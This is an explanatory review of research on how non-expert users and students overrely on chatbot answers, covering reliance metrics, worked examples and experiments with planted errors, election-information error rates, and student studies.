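# Overreliance on chatbot answers among non-expert users and students

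## What do trust, reliance and overreliance mean?

Overreliance on a chatbot means adopting its answer when that answer is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that can produce a reply to almost any question. People with no special training use them for homework, legal problems and medical worries. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such a tool for health information or advice within the past year. Someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer will find it hard to check the chatbot's reply.

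Experts can overrely on language models too. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct answer. It gets less news coverage, but it also leaves the user without the right answer.

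### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment from the text so far, adding one of the likely ones, and repeating the process with the longer text. The primer *Language Models* (2023) likens this to finishing a sentence with a phone's autocomplete. If the sentence is about the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, the likely continuation is "1776", which is correct. For a more obscure question, the training text may not determine the answer. The model still produces a fluent continuation, which researchers call a hallucination when it is false.

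Readers can't judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answer by its fluency. "The bridge opened in 1887" and "the bridge opened in 1878" have the same grammar and the same confident tone. Training data contains many sentences of this form, but the opening year of a particular bridge may appear only once or not at all, so a model can write the sentence fluently and still get the year wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep hallucinating because of how developers train and test them. Most tests give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes abstains. They compare the model to a student facing a hard exam. Many chatbots now use web search, which can supply better material and links for the user to follow, but the chatbot still generates the text around those links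 by prediction.

Chatbots also usually add steps, reasons and details to their answers, including the wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this supporting text makes a case for the answer without necessarily reflecting how the model arrived at it.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Researchers distinguished trust from reliance while studying autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of that work, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. They gave examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for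 24 hours before the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, and a student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement also matter.

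The link between trust and reliance can depend on the interface. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants edited text that a language model had written, and the researchers treated fewer edits as greater reliance. Trust and reliance correlated at 0.57 with a plain interface, but the correlation was no longer significant with an interface that set out the evidence for each claim. A trust questionnaire might have predicted behaviour fairly well with the first interface but poorly with the second.

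Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, here a belief that a chatbot is more accurate than it is. The idea extends to reliance, which is calibrated when how much a person relies on answers matches how often the answers are right. Because trust can match capability on average and still miss variation, Lee and See used a second term, "resolution", for how precisely trust follows differences in capability. For example, a user who believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time, when it is, does not overtrust it. But if they are 80% confident in every answer, they can't pick out the 20% that are wrong.

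Lower trust need not mean better reliance, because a warning that makes someone doubt every answer equally will make them follow fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their 500 US participants structured information about the risks of language models, while a comparison group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The group given the risk information had lower trust (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but its confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot was not significantly different (3.85 against 3.97). Participants did not have to accept or reject answers of known accuracy, so the experiment shows a change in attitude but not whether behaviour changed.

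### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe the behaviour, where the vertical bar reads "given that":

- **Overreliance rate** = P(follow | answer wrong), the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the person adopts.
- **Underreliance rate** = P(reject | answer right), the share of its right answers that the person turns down.

Each rate has a different denominator. The overreliance rate is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that a person adopts. If a chatbot gets one question in twenty wrong, someone who adopts every wrong answer has an overreliance rate of 100%, but this lowers their accuracy by at most five percentage points.

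A single overall rate of following advice cannot replace the pair, as an example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows. An AI system gives advice on ten yes-or-no questions and is right on seven. A person follows the advice on seven questions and overrides it, giving the other answer, on three. If the system was wrong on all three of those, the person scores ten out of ten. If it was right on all three, the person scores four. A person who follows 70% of the advice without any ability to tell good from bad can expect to get 58% of the answers right. The rate of following is 70% in all three cases.

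Most researchers now measure the effect of advice by asking people for an answer before and after they read it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 US crowdworkers two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked for two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, and answered again. The advice was randomly good or bad, and right answers earned a bonus at both stages. For the jars, where few people copy a number exactly, the researchers computed the weight of advice, which is the change from the first estimate to the final one divided by the difference between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 400, reads 800 and settles on 600 has a weight of 0.5.

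The user's first answer, given before seeing the chatbot's advice, distinguishes cases that end with the same result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. The table below follows that scheme and assumes that when the advice and the final answer are both wrong, the user has given the chatbot's answer.

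| First answer | Chatbot | Final answer | Final answer alone suggests | First answer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | The advice cost the person a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | The person was wrong already |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | The person held on to a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct override | The person found the answer on a second try |
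| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct following | The advice repaired an error |
| Right | Right | Right | Correct following | The person needed no help |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | The person passed up a correction |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | The person gave up an answer that the advice confirmed |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer matches the advice, the final answer can't show reliance, since the person may have ignored the advice. Many researchers therefore drop those cases. Bo and colleagues did so and kept 87.1% of their LSAT data, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only interactions where the person and the system initially disagreed. Two published overreliance rates may differ only because one study dropped these cases and the other did not. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, a person had already reached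 the same wrong answer in 20 of those cases, and the person switches to the chatbot's answer in 40 of the other 80. The overreliance rate is 60% if all cases count and 50% if only disagreements do.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer in the answer-then-advice design, and that many real decisions don't involve an initial answer. Bo and colleagues chose the design partly because crowdworkers who see the advice immediately have less reason to think, which can artificially increase overreliance. A student who pastes a question straight into a chatbot is in much the same position, so answer-then-advice experiments may well understate overreliance in ordinary use. Most of the evidence still comes from these experiments, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Records of real conversations show what a user types next but, as *Signals,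 Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, reveal little about the user's beliefs or later decisions.

### When overreliance and a net benefit coexist

In a hypothetical example, a user working alone gets 60% of questions right. With a chatbot, they follow 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They find the right answer half the time when they override a wrong one, but never when they override a right one, because each question has only one correct answer.

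Let *a* be the chatbot's accuracy. Right answers that the user follows contribute 0.9*a*. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total; the user overrides a fifth of them and gets half of those right, which contributes 0.1(1 − *a*). Hence

final accuracy = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.8*a* + 0.10.

The user, who scores 60% alone, scores 74% with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time but only 50% with one that is right half the time. They break even when the chatbot is right 62.5% of the time (*a* = 0.625). The overreliance rate is 80% in all three cases, and whether the chatbot helps or harms the user depends on how often it is right.

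At *a* = 0.8, the user gets 26 of 100 questions wrong: 16 by adopting wrong answers, 8 by rejecting right ones, and 2 by replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer. Most of these errors come from following the chatbot too much, yet copying every answer would have scored 80, compared with the user's 74. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same tension in the research literature. Teams of people and AI score below the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while a count of the errors suggests too much.

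Guo and colleagues address this by separating the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the other from following it on the wrong occasions. They use "overreliance" only for following the AI more often overall than a rational decision-maker would. The rates above use the more common definition, which judges each answer separately.

A second invented user is warier and follows 70% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. When this user overrides a wrong answer, they also find the right one half the time.

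| Chatbot's accuracy | Either user alone | Copying every answer | First user | Warier user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 62.5% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The warier user has half the overreliance rate but scores lower whenever the chatbot is right more than half the time, because rejecting 30% of the right answers lowers their score more than the extra caution raises it. Yet they are the better judge by one common yardstick, the ratio of how often a person follows right answers to how often they follow wrong ones, at 1.75 against 1.125. The overreliance rate alone would rank these two people in the wrong order, and their scores alone would hide the fact that the first user adopts four in five wrong answers. Studies therefore need to report how often people follow right answers, how often they follow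 wrong ones, and how often the chatbot was right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately.

Real participants show the same trade-off between resisting wrong advice and using correct advice. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice on five trials lowered non-experts' accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who best resisted that advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the advice was right (a rank correlation of −0.42). Five trials are too few to measure any one person's resistance well, but the negative correlation fits general scepticism better than a talent for spotting errors.

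In Bo and colleagues' study, participants did better on LSAT questions with a model's advice, even though the advice was wrong half the time. They got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% after reading the advice. Copying all of it would have given them about 50%. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the model had it.

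## How often do people follow a chatbot that is wrong?

To measure how often people follow wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. They gave participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right.

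The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Participants could question the chatbot as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but this matters little because the instructions determined whether its answers were right.

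### Four in five wrong answers adopted

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 238 of whom had access to a chatbot. Those 238 opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers. They had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, but they still followed 79.8% of the wrong ones.

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although half of the available chatbot answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

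Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. Across all their experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They replaced it with the right answer 19.7% of the time and with a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. The researchers count every adopted wrong answer as surrender.

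That count overstates the evidence for the theory. It includes anyone who had already settled on 10 cents before reading the same wrong answer in the chat, even though they didn't surrender any judgement. The experiments did not collect people's answers before they used the chatbot, so there is no way to identify these cases. There may be many, because people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong and the chatbot's errors were the ones people tend to make.

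The 79.8% figure also leaves out the puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. If those are included, people opened the chat and adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give one (0.528 × 0.798).

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems. Access to a chatbot with the wrong answer lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 percentage points. This drop measures harm better than the rate of following does, because it excludes mistakes that people would have made anyway. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened it, and accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. On that assumption, for every 100 wrong answers people read, they adopted about 80 but gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without the chatbot.

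The gain from a right chatbot was larger than the loss from a wrong one, at 25 points. The two conditions average 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. If their behaviour stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, they would break even with a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time. That threshold is low because people often get these puzzles wrong on their own. A person who would have said 10 cents anyway loses nothing when the chatbot also says 10 cents.

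### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Participants in both experiments could use the chatbot on six puzzles and worked alone on one, placed at random among them, which served as the baseline.

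| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2: no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Without rewards and feedback they did this poorly, and under the time limit they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. However, the time limit's effect on this difference was not statistically significant. Running out of time also counted as a wrong answer, so some apparent overrides may come from people who never finished typing.

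The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6% among people without a chatbot. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right, better than people working alone with unlimited time, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the chatbot often, so the comparison is not randomised, but it shows how much a hurried user's score can depend on whether the chatbot is right.

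Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people overrode wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers a little more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

Yet rewards and feedback did not appear to reduce the harm from wrong answers. They also helped people who were working alone, whose accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without rewards and feedback (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by about 19 points with them (from 64.2% to 45.5%). People with rewards and feedback overrode more of the chatbot's errors, but they would also have solved more puzzles on their own. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two losses could easily be chance.

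Overall, participants without rewards scored higher with the chatbot than alone (49.6% against 42.4%), while those with rewards and feedback scored about the same either way (63.3% against 64.2%). The chatbot was wrong half the time, so it was of little use to participants who could already solve most of the problems.

Shaw and Nave gave the rewards and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two made people more careful. Seven puzzles are also too few to test whether people learn from outcome feedback when they get advice many times.

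In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Average confidence was 82.2% on puzzles with the chatbot and 77.5% on the one without, and it was no lower when the chatbot was wrong. Still, an answer that a person rated 10 points higher had 22% greater odds of being right.

### Who followed wrong answers most?

Participants also answered three questions about their trust in AI, completed a scale of need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). When the chat gave a wrong answer, the odds of adopting it instead of correcting it were about 4.4 times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust. The odds were roughly half as high for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and a little over a third as high for people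 one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence.

Of trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence, trust was the most consistent predictor. In the second experiment, it was the only one of the three that predicted who would follow the chatbot. In the first, people high in need for cognition opened the chat less often and were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. Their higher accuracy may therefore come partly from consulting the chatbot less often.

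These links may not be causal. Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led some of them to describe themselves as more trusting. The fluid intelligence result may also have little to do with attitudes to AI, because people who are good at puzzles are more likely to know that the ball costs 5 cents, whatever answer the chatbot gives.

### Giving up "I don't know"

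Outside a test, people can usually leave a question unanswered if they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether they still do so when a chatbot offers an answer. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

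The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually get them wrong. In the first experiment, people could query the model live, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 36% without AI to 6% with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using stored answers from the model (Study 1b), and the share fell from 44% to 3%. Blank replies and random typing counted as declining, while a hesitant guess counted as an answer.

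Study 2, with 812 people, also measured confidence and accuracy. It added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Study 2 | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no stakes | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
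| AI, stakes | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without stakes, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (10% versus 28%), and were far more confident. Some of them must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right, a possibility that the puzzles left open. If people had used the chatbot only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, and the share of correct answers would not have fallen.

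With money at stake, people were a little more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were correct. But they almost never declined to answer, even though answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. At the rates in the table, people with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without it.

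Marcoccia and colleagues had mentioned the stakes only at the start of Study 2 and suspected that people forgot them, so in Study 3 they repeated the payment rule beside every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of questions, up from 2%, but people without AI declined 41% under the same rule. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a summary does above search results. Without stakes, accuracy was 27% for people who saw no AI answer and 7% for people who saw one. Because nobody chose whether to see the AI's answer, the 20-point drop can't come from a difference between people who ask chatbots for help and people who don't.

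The researchers argue that this behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and someone who has usually found chatbots right has a good reason to replace "I don't know" with a chatbot's answer. The experiments show what happens when that expectation fails, but not how often people should have noticed that the advice was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a chatbot that is usually right.

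Not all of the stored answers were wrong. One of the three about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* was that it is green, which the researchers' marking scheme accepted. A participant who copied it would have scored a point, so the accuracy figures for people with AI are, if anything, slightly too high.

### When people could check the source

Film details are hard to check from memory, but in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) gave people the videos to check. The 917 people in the final sample, all from the US or UK, answered questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Every answer was in one of three videos on the screen, all under five minutes long and some under one.

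Roughly a third of the participants had only the videos. Another third also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos and gave accurate answers. The rest had an assistant that was equally helpful for two rounds of three questions, but the researchers instructed it to give plausible false answers in the third round. More than 90% of its answers in that round were wrong.

In the round with a deceptive assistant, people who had not watched the part of the video containing the answer got only about 20% of the questions right, about 30 points below the score of people who had not watched it and had no assistant. For people who had watched it, the drop was 9 points with short videos and 5 with long ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 on a five-point scale in every condition.

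People chose whether to watch the relevant part of the video, so some of this contrast may reflect differences between those who watched and those who didn't. Those who watched despite having an assistant may have been unusually careful, and may have been right more often for reasons other than watching. Without an assistant, people answered about a quarter of the questions without seeing the relevant part, compared with 45% for short videos and 60% for long ones in the deceptive round.

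Some participants became suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. The deceptive assistant also no longer saved people time on short videos, which suggests that some spent that time checking. Most did not check, even though it would have taken a few minutes at most. Møller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI-based search in which people also relied too much on wrong answers.

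Møller and colleagues stress that this result measures what happens when an assistant that has earned people's trust becomes unreliable. After two helpful rounds, participants had good evidence that the assistant worked, and they had no warning that it had changed.

### Error rates in ordinary use

All of these experiments used error rates far above those of a good chatbot answering ordinary questions. Shaw and Nave set theirs at 50%, and the other two teams made nearly every answer wrong in the key conditions. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their film questions in July 2026, all three models failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle, but answered most of the others correctly, including the one about the football uniform.

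Tests of voting questions before the US midterm elections of November 2026 give a more realistic picture. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven AI services, in which 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The rate varied widely by service: one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The study covered 151,872 answers on voting and candidates, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

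A separate test in June gave a similar figure. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten states and found that 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were mainly correct but left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. In Spanish, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose to 18%. The researchers picked states with recent rule changes and disputes, where errors are more likely. They also reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards found in the consumer apps.

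Error rates are higher when answers are marked more strictly. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. One wrong date is enough to fail a long answer under that standard, even if the answer directs the voter to the right polling place.

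These figures make the laboratory results less alarming in one respect, because people adopt fewer wrong answers when a chatbot is wrong less often. If a chatbot gives wrong answers 13.9% of the time and people adopt 80% of them, they adopt about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 40 if the chatbot is wrong half the time. If the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had used a chatbot with the 13.9% error rate and behaved the same way, they would have solved about 66% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone.

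However, the calculation uses the rate at which people followed a chatbot on puzzles, and voters may behave differently. When voters do accept a chatbot's error, it may also replace a right answer more often than it did in the laboratory. Many people would have got the puzzles wrong without a chatbot, whereas a voter could look up the registration deadline on an official website.

A chatbot with a low average error rate can also be wrong most of the time on some types of question. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which free versions of ChatGPT judged whether research had supported 719 hypotheses from business journals. They were right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, but they correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Those models are now out of date, and current ones may do much better. But a user who mainly asks the types of question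 a chatbot handles badly can face an error rate as high as those in the laboratory studies without knowing it.

A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily mean that people will catch more of the remaining errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop checking once chatbots are right often enough. The video experiment gives this some support. People with an assistant sometimes asked it a question without watching the relevant part of the video. Between the first round and the third, the share of questions on which they did this rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Practice with the task may explain some of the increase, but people also had little reason to check the assistant's answers in the first two rounds.

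## How do students fare when a chatbot errs on their task?

Students usually encounter a chatbot's own errors rather than ones planted by researchers, and in a subject they are supposed to be learning. They may know enough to spot a mistake, or they may have a textbook, answer key or program to test the answer with. Studies of students' work are much smaller than the experiments with planted errors, and several used now-outdated models. But their tasks usefully differ in whether a student could check an answer without already knowing the subject.

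### Physics problems in 2023

An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 university students in physics and other technical subjects four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The students had 30 minutes, and 27 could use ChatGPT while 12 could use Google. The researchers chose problems that neither tool would solve outright but for which both could give useful hints.

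The ChatGPT users scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12, and the Google users 1.83. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero, compared with one of the 12 Google users. Students pasted in the question unchanged for 42% of ChatGPT queries, but only 4% of Google searches. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of final answers came from ChatGPT. One student told the interviewer, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

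The comparison between ChatGPT and Google users is weak. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and nine of the 12 Google users took part online while every ChatGPT user came in person. Both groups also scored so low that they differed by less than one point, and Krupp and colleagues acknowledged that the problems may have been too hard. The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would have affected ordinary coursework.

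Krupp and colleagues let students rate each ChatGPT answer good, neutral or bad, and two physicists marked the answers for correctness. Students rated 165 answers, 47% of them good, 29% neutral and 24% bad. The physicists found only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct. The researchers report a true-positive rate of 91%, meaning that students recognised most right answers, and a false-positive rate of 57%.

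It is unclear what the 57% false-positive rate is a percentage of. Such a rate would normally be the share of wrong answers that students accepted, but the paper describes it as over half of all ChatGPT's answers. That can't be right, because students rated only 47% of the answers good. Two other readings fit the published numbers. The 57% could be the share of wrong answers that students rated good, leaving out neutral ratings, or the share of good ratings that went to wrong answers. If the physicists' 22% holds for the rated answers, either reading implies that students gave good ratings to somewhat more than a third of all the wrong answers they rated.

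In *Students’ perceptions of using ChatGPT in a physics class*, Ding, Li and colleagues studied 40 students in the southern United States who could regain exam marks by asking ChatGPT about questions they had got wrong. The students reported whether they agreed with each of its answers. ChatGPT answered 307 of 362 questions correctly. Students agreed with 30 of the 55 wrong answers (55%) and 295 of the 307 right ones (96%), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Still, 19 of the 40 students agreed with every answer.

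These students had the exam key and had been told in the instructions that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Some may have rushed through the assignment without looking at the key. The students also asked only about questions they had already failed, where their own knowledge was least likely to help.

Engineering students did much better with a newer model. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted wrong answers 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time, so underreliance was more common than overreliance.

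The model's age probably doesn't explain this difference. The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, and all the students had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both. The survey also asked them directly whether each solution was correct, a question students aren't asked when they do homework. The test included only two wrong answers, so the 7.9% could easily have been much higher or lower with other questions.

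### Multiple-choice questions with a model's answers

In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a model's answers changes students' scores. They recruited master's students at a German university, 36 from a course on interactive visual data analysis and 34 from one on computer vision. The data analysis test had five questions and the computer vision test had eight. Each question had four options, and students got a point for each option they correctly marked true or false.

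Everyone took the test twice, with a suggested break of an hour. The researchers randomly assigned students to see GPT-4o's answers and explanations on the first attempt, on the second, or not at all. The clearest comparison comes from the students who first worked alone and then saw the answers:

| Course | GPT-4o's score | Students alone | Same students with GPT-4o's answers | Students who improved, stayed the same, got worse |
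|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis (11 students) | 90.0% | 80.9% | 85.5% | 7, 2, 2 |
| Computer vision (9 students) | 84.4% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 0, 7, 2 |

Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that a model's answers help students who know less about a subject and may harm those who know more. But they inferred prior knowledge from the difference between the courses instead of measuring it for each student, and the model's accuracy relative to the students also differed between courses. GPT-4o beat the average student in data analysis, so copying its answers would usually raise a score there, but it did worse than the average student in computer vision, where copying would usually lower one.

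The computer vision students copied little from the chatbot. If all nine had adopted every chatbot answer, their average would have fallen from 30.3 points out of 32 to 27. It fell only to 30.0, because two students did slightly worse. This fits the idea that people who know a subject can keep their right answers, although having already committed to an answer may also have helped.

The nine students who saw GPT-4o's answers on their first attempt at the computer vision test averaged 86.1%, while the two groups working alone averaged 91.4% and 94.8%. The nine may have been weaker students rather than harmed by seeing the model's answers before thinking, since their answers resembled GPT-4o's no more closely than those of the higher-scoring group did. None of the study's effects was statistically significant in the researchers' preferred test, though the improvement in data analysis came close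 (p = 0.058).

On 70 data analysis questions, GPT-4o scored 86.9% on average across different prompts, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 91.2%. A student who copied the newer model's answers would usually do better, whether or not they could recognise its remaining errors.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In some subjects, software can check an answer. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, alongside the code. For example, it might require that removing an item from a queue returns the item at the front. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the code always meets the specification, and reports an error if it can't. A student who doesn't know whether a chatbot's code is right can run the verifier on it.

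In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 14 of the 16 students in a master's course at the University of Porto. Each student had up to 30 minutes for each of two Dafny problems, one with ChatGPT running on GPT-4.1 and one without, in randomised order. Students averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with it, but only five passed without it.

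When ChatGPT's code failed, twelve students pasted the verifier's error messages into the chat, in 43 of the 103 prompts. This was the most common way to try to repair an answer. It did not always work, and many students still had to edit the code themselves.

A verifier checks code against a specification, but it does not check whether the specification covers everything the exercise requires. In half of the tasks, students were given the specification and only had to write the code. With ChatGPT, they averaged 19.52 points on these tasks, but 15.26 on tasks where they also had to write the specification. The gap may partly reflect ChatGPT's weakness at writing specifications, which Carreira and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples online. Passing the verifier was also weaker evidence of a correct answer on the tasks where students wrote the specification themselves.

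Students' trust in ChatGPT did not always match their success with it. Seven students said they trusted its responses and seven said they did not. One student wrote no code on the problem without ChatGPT and scored zero, then scored 19 with its help, but still distrusted it. That student's solution had failed verification, so the doubt was reasonable even though the solution was nearly right. Another was tired, got working code quickly and trusted ChatGPT strongly. A third received a correct solution, did not recognise that it was correct and asked for changes. Carreira and colleagues did not report a correlation between trust and scores, so the only evidence of a mismatch is individual cases like these.

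### Could the student check the answer?

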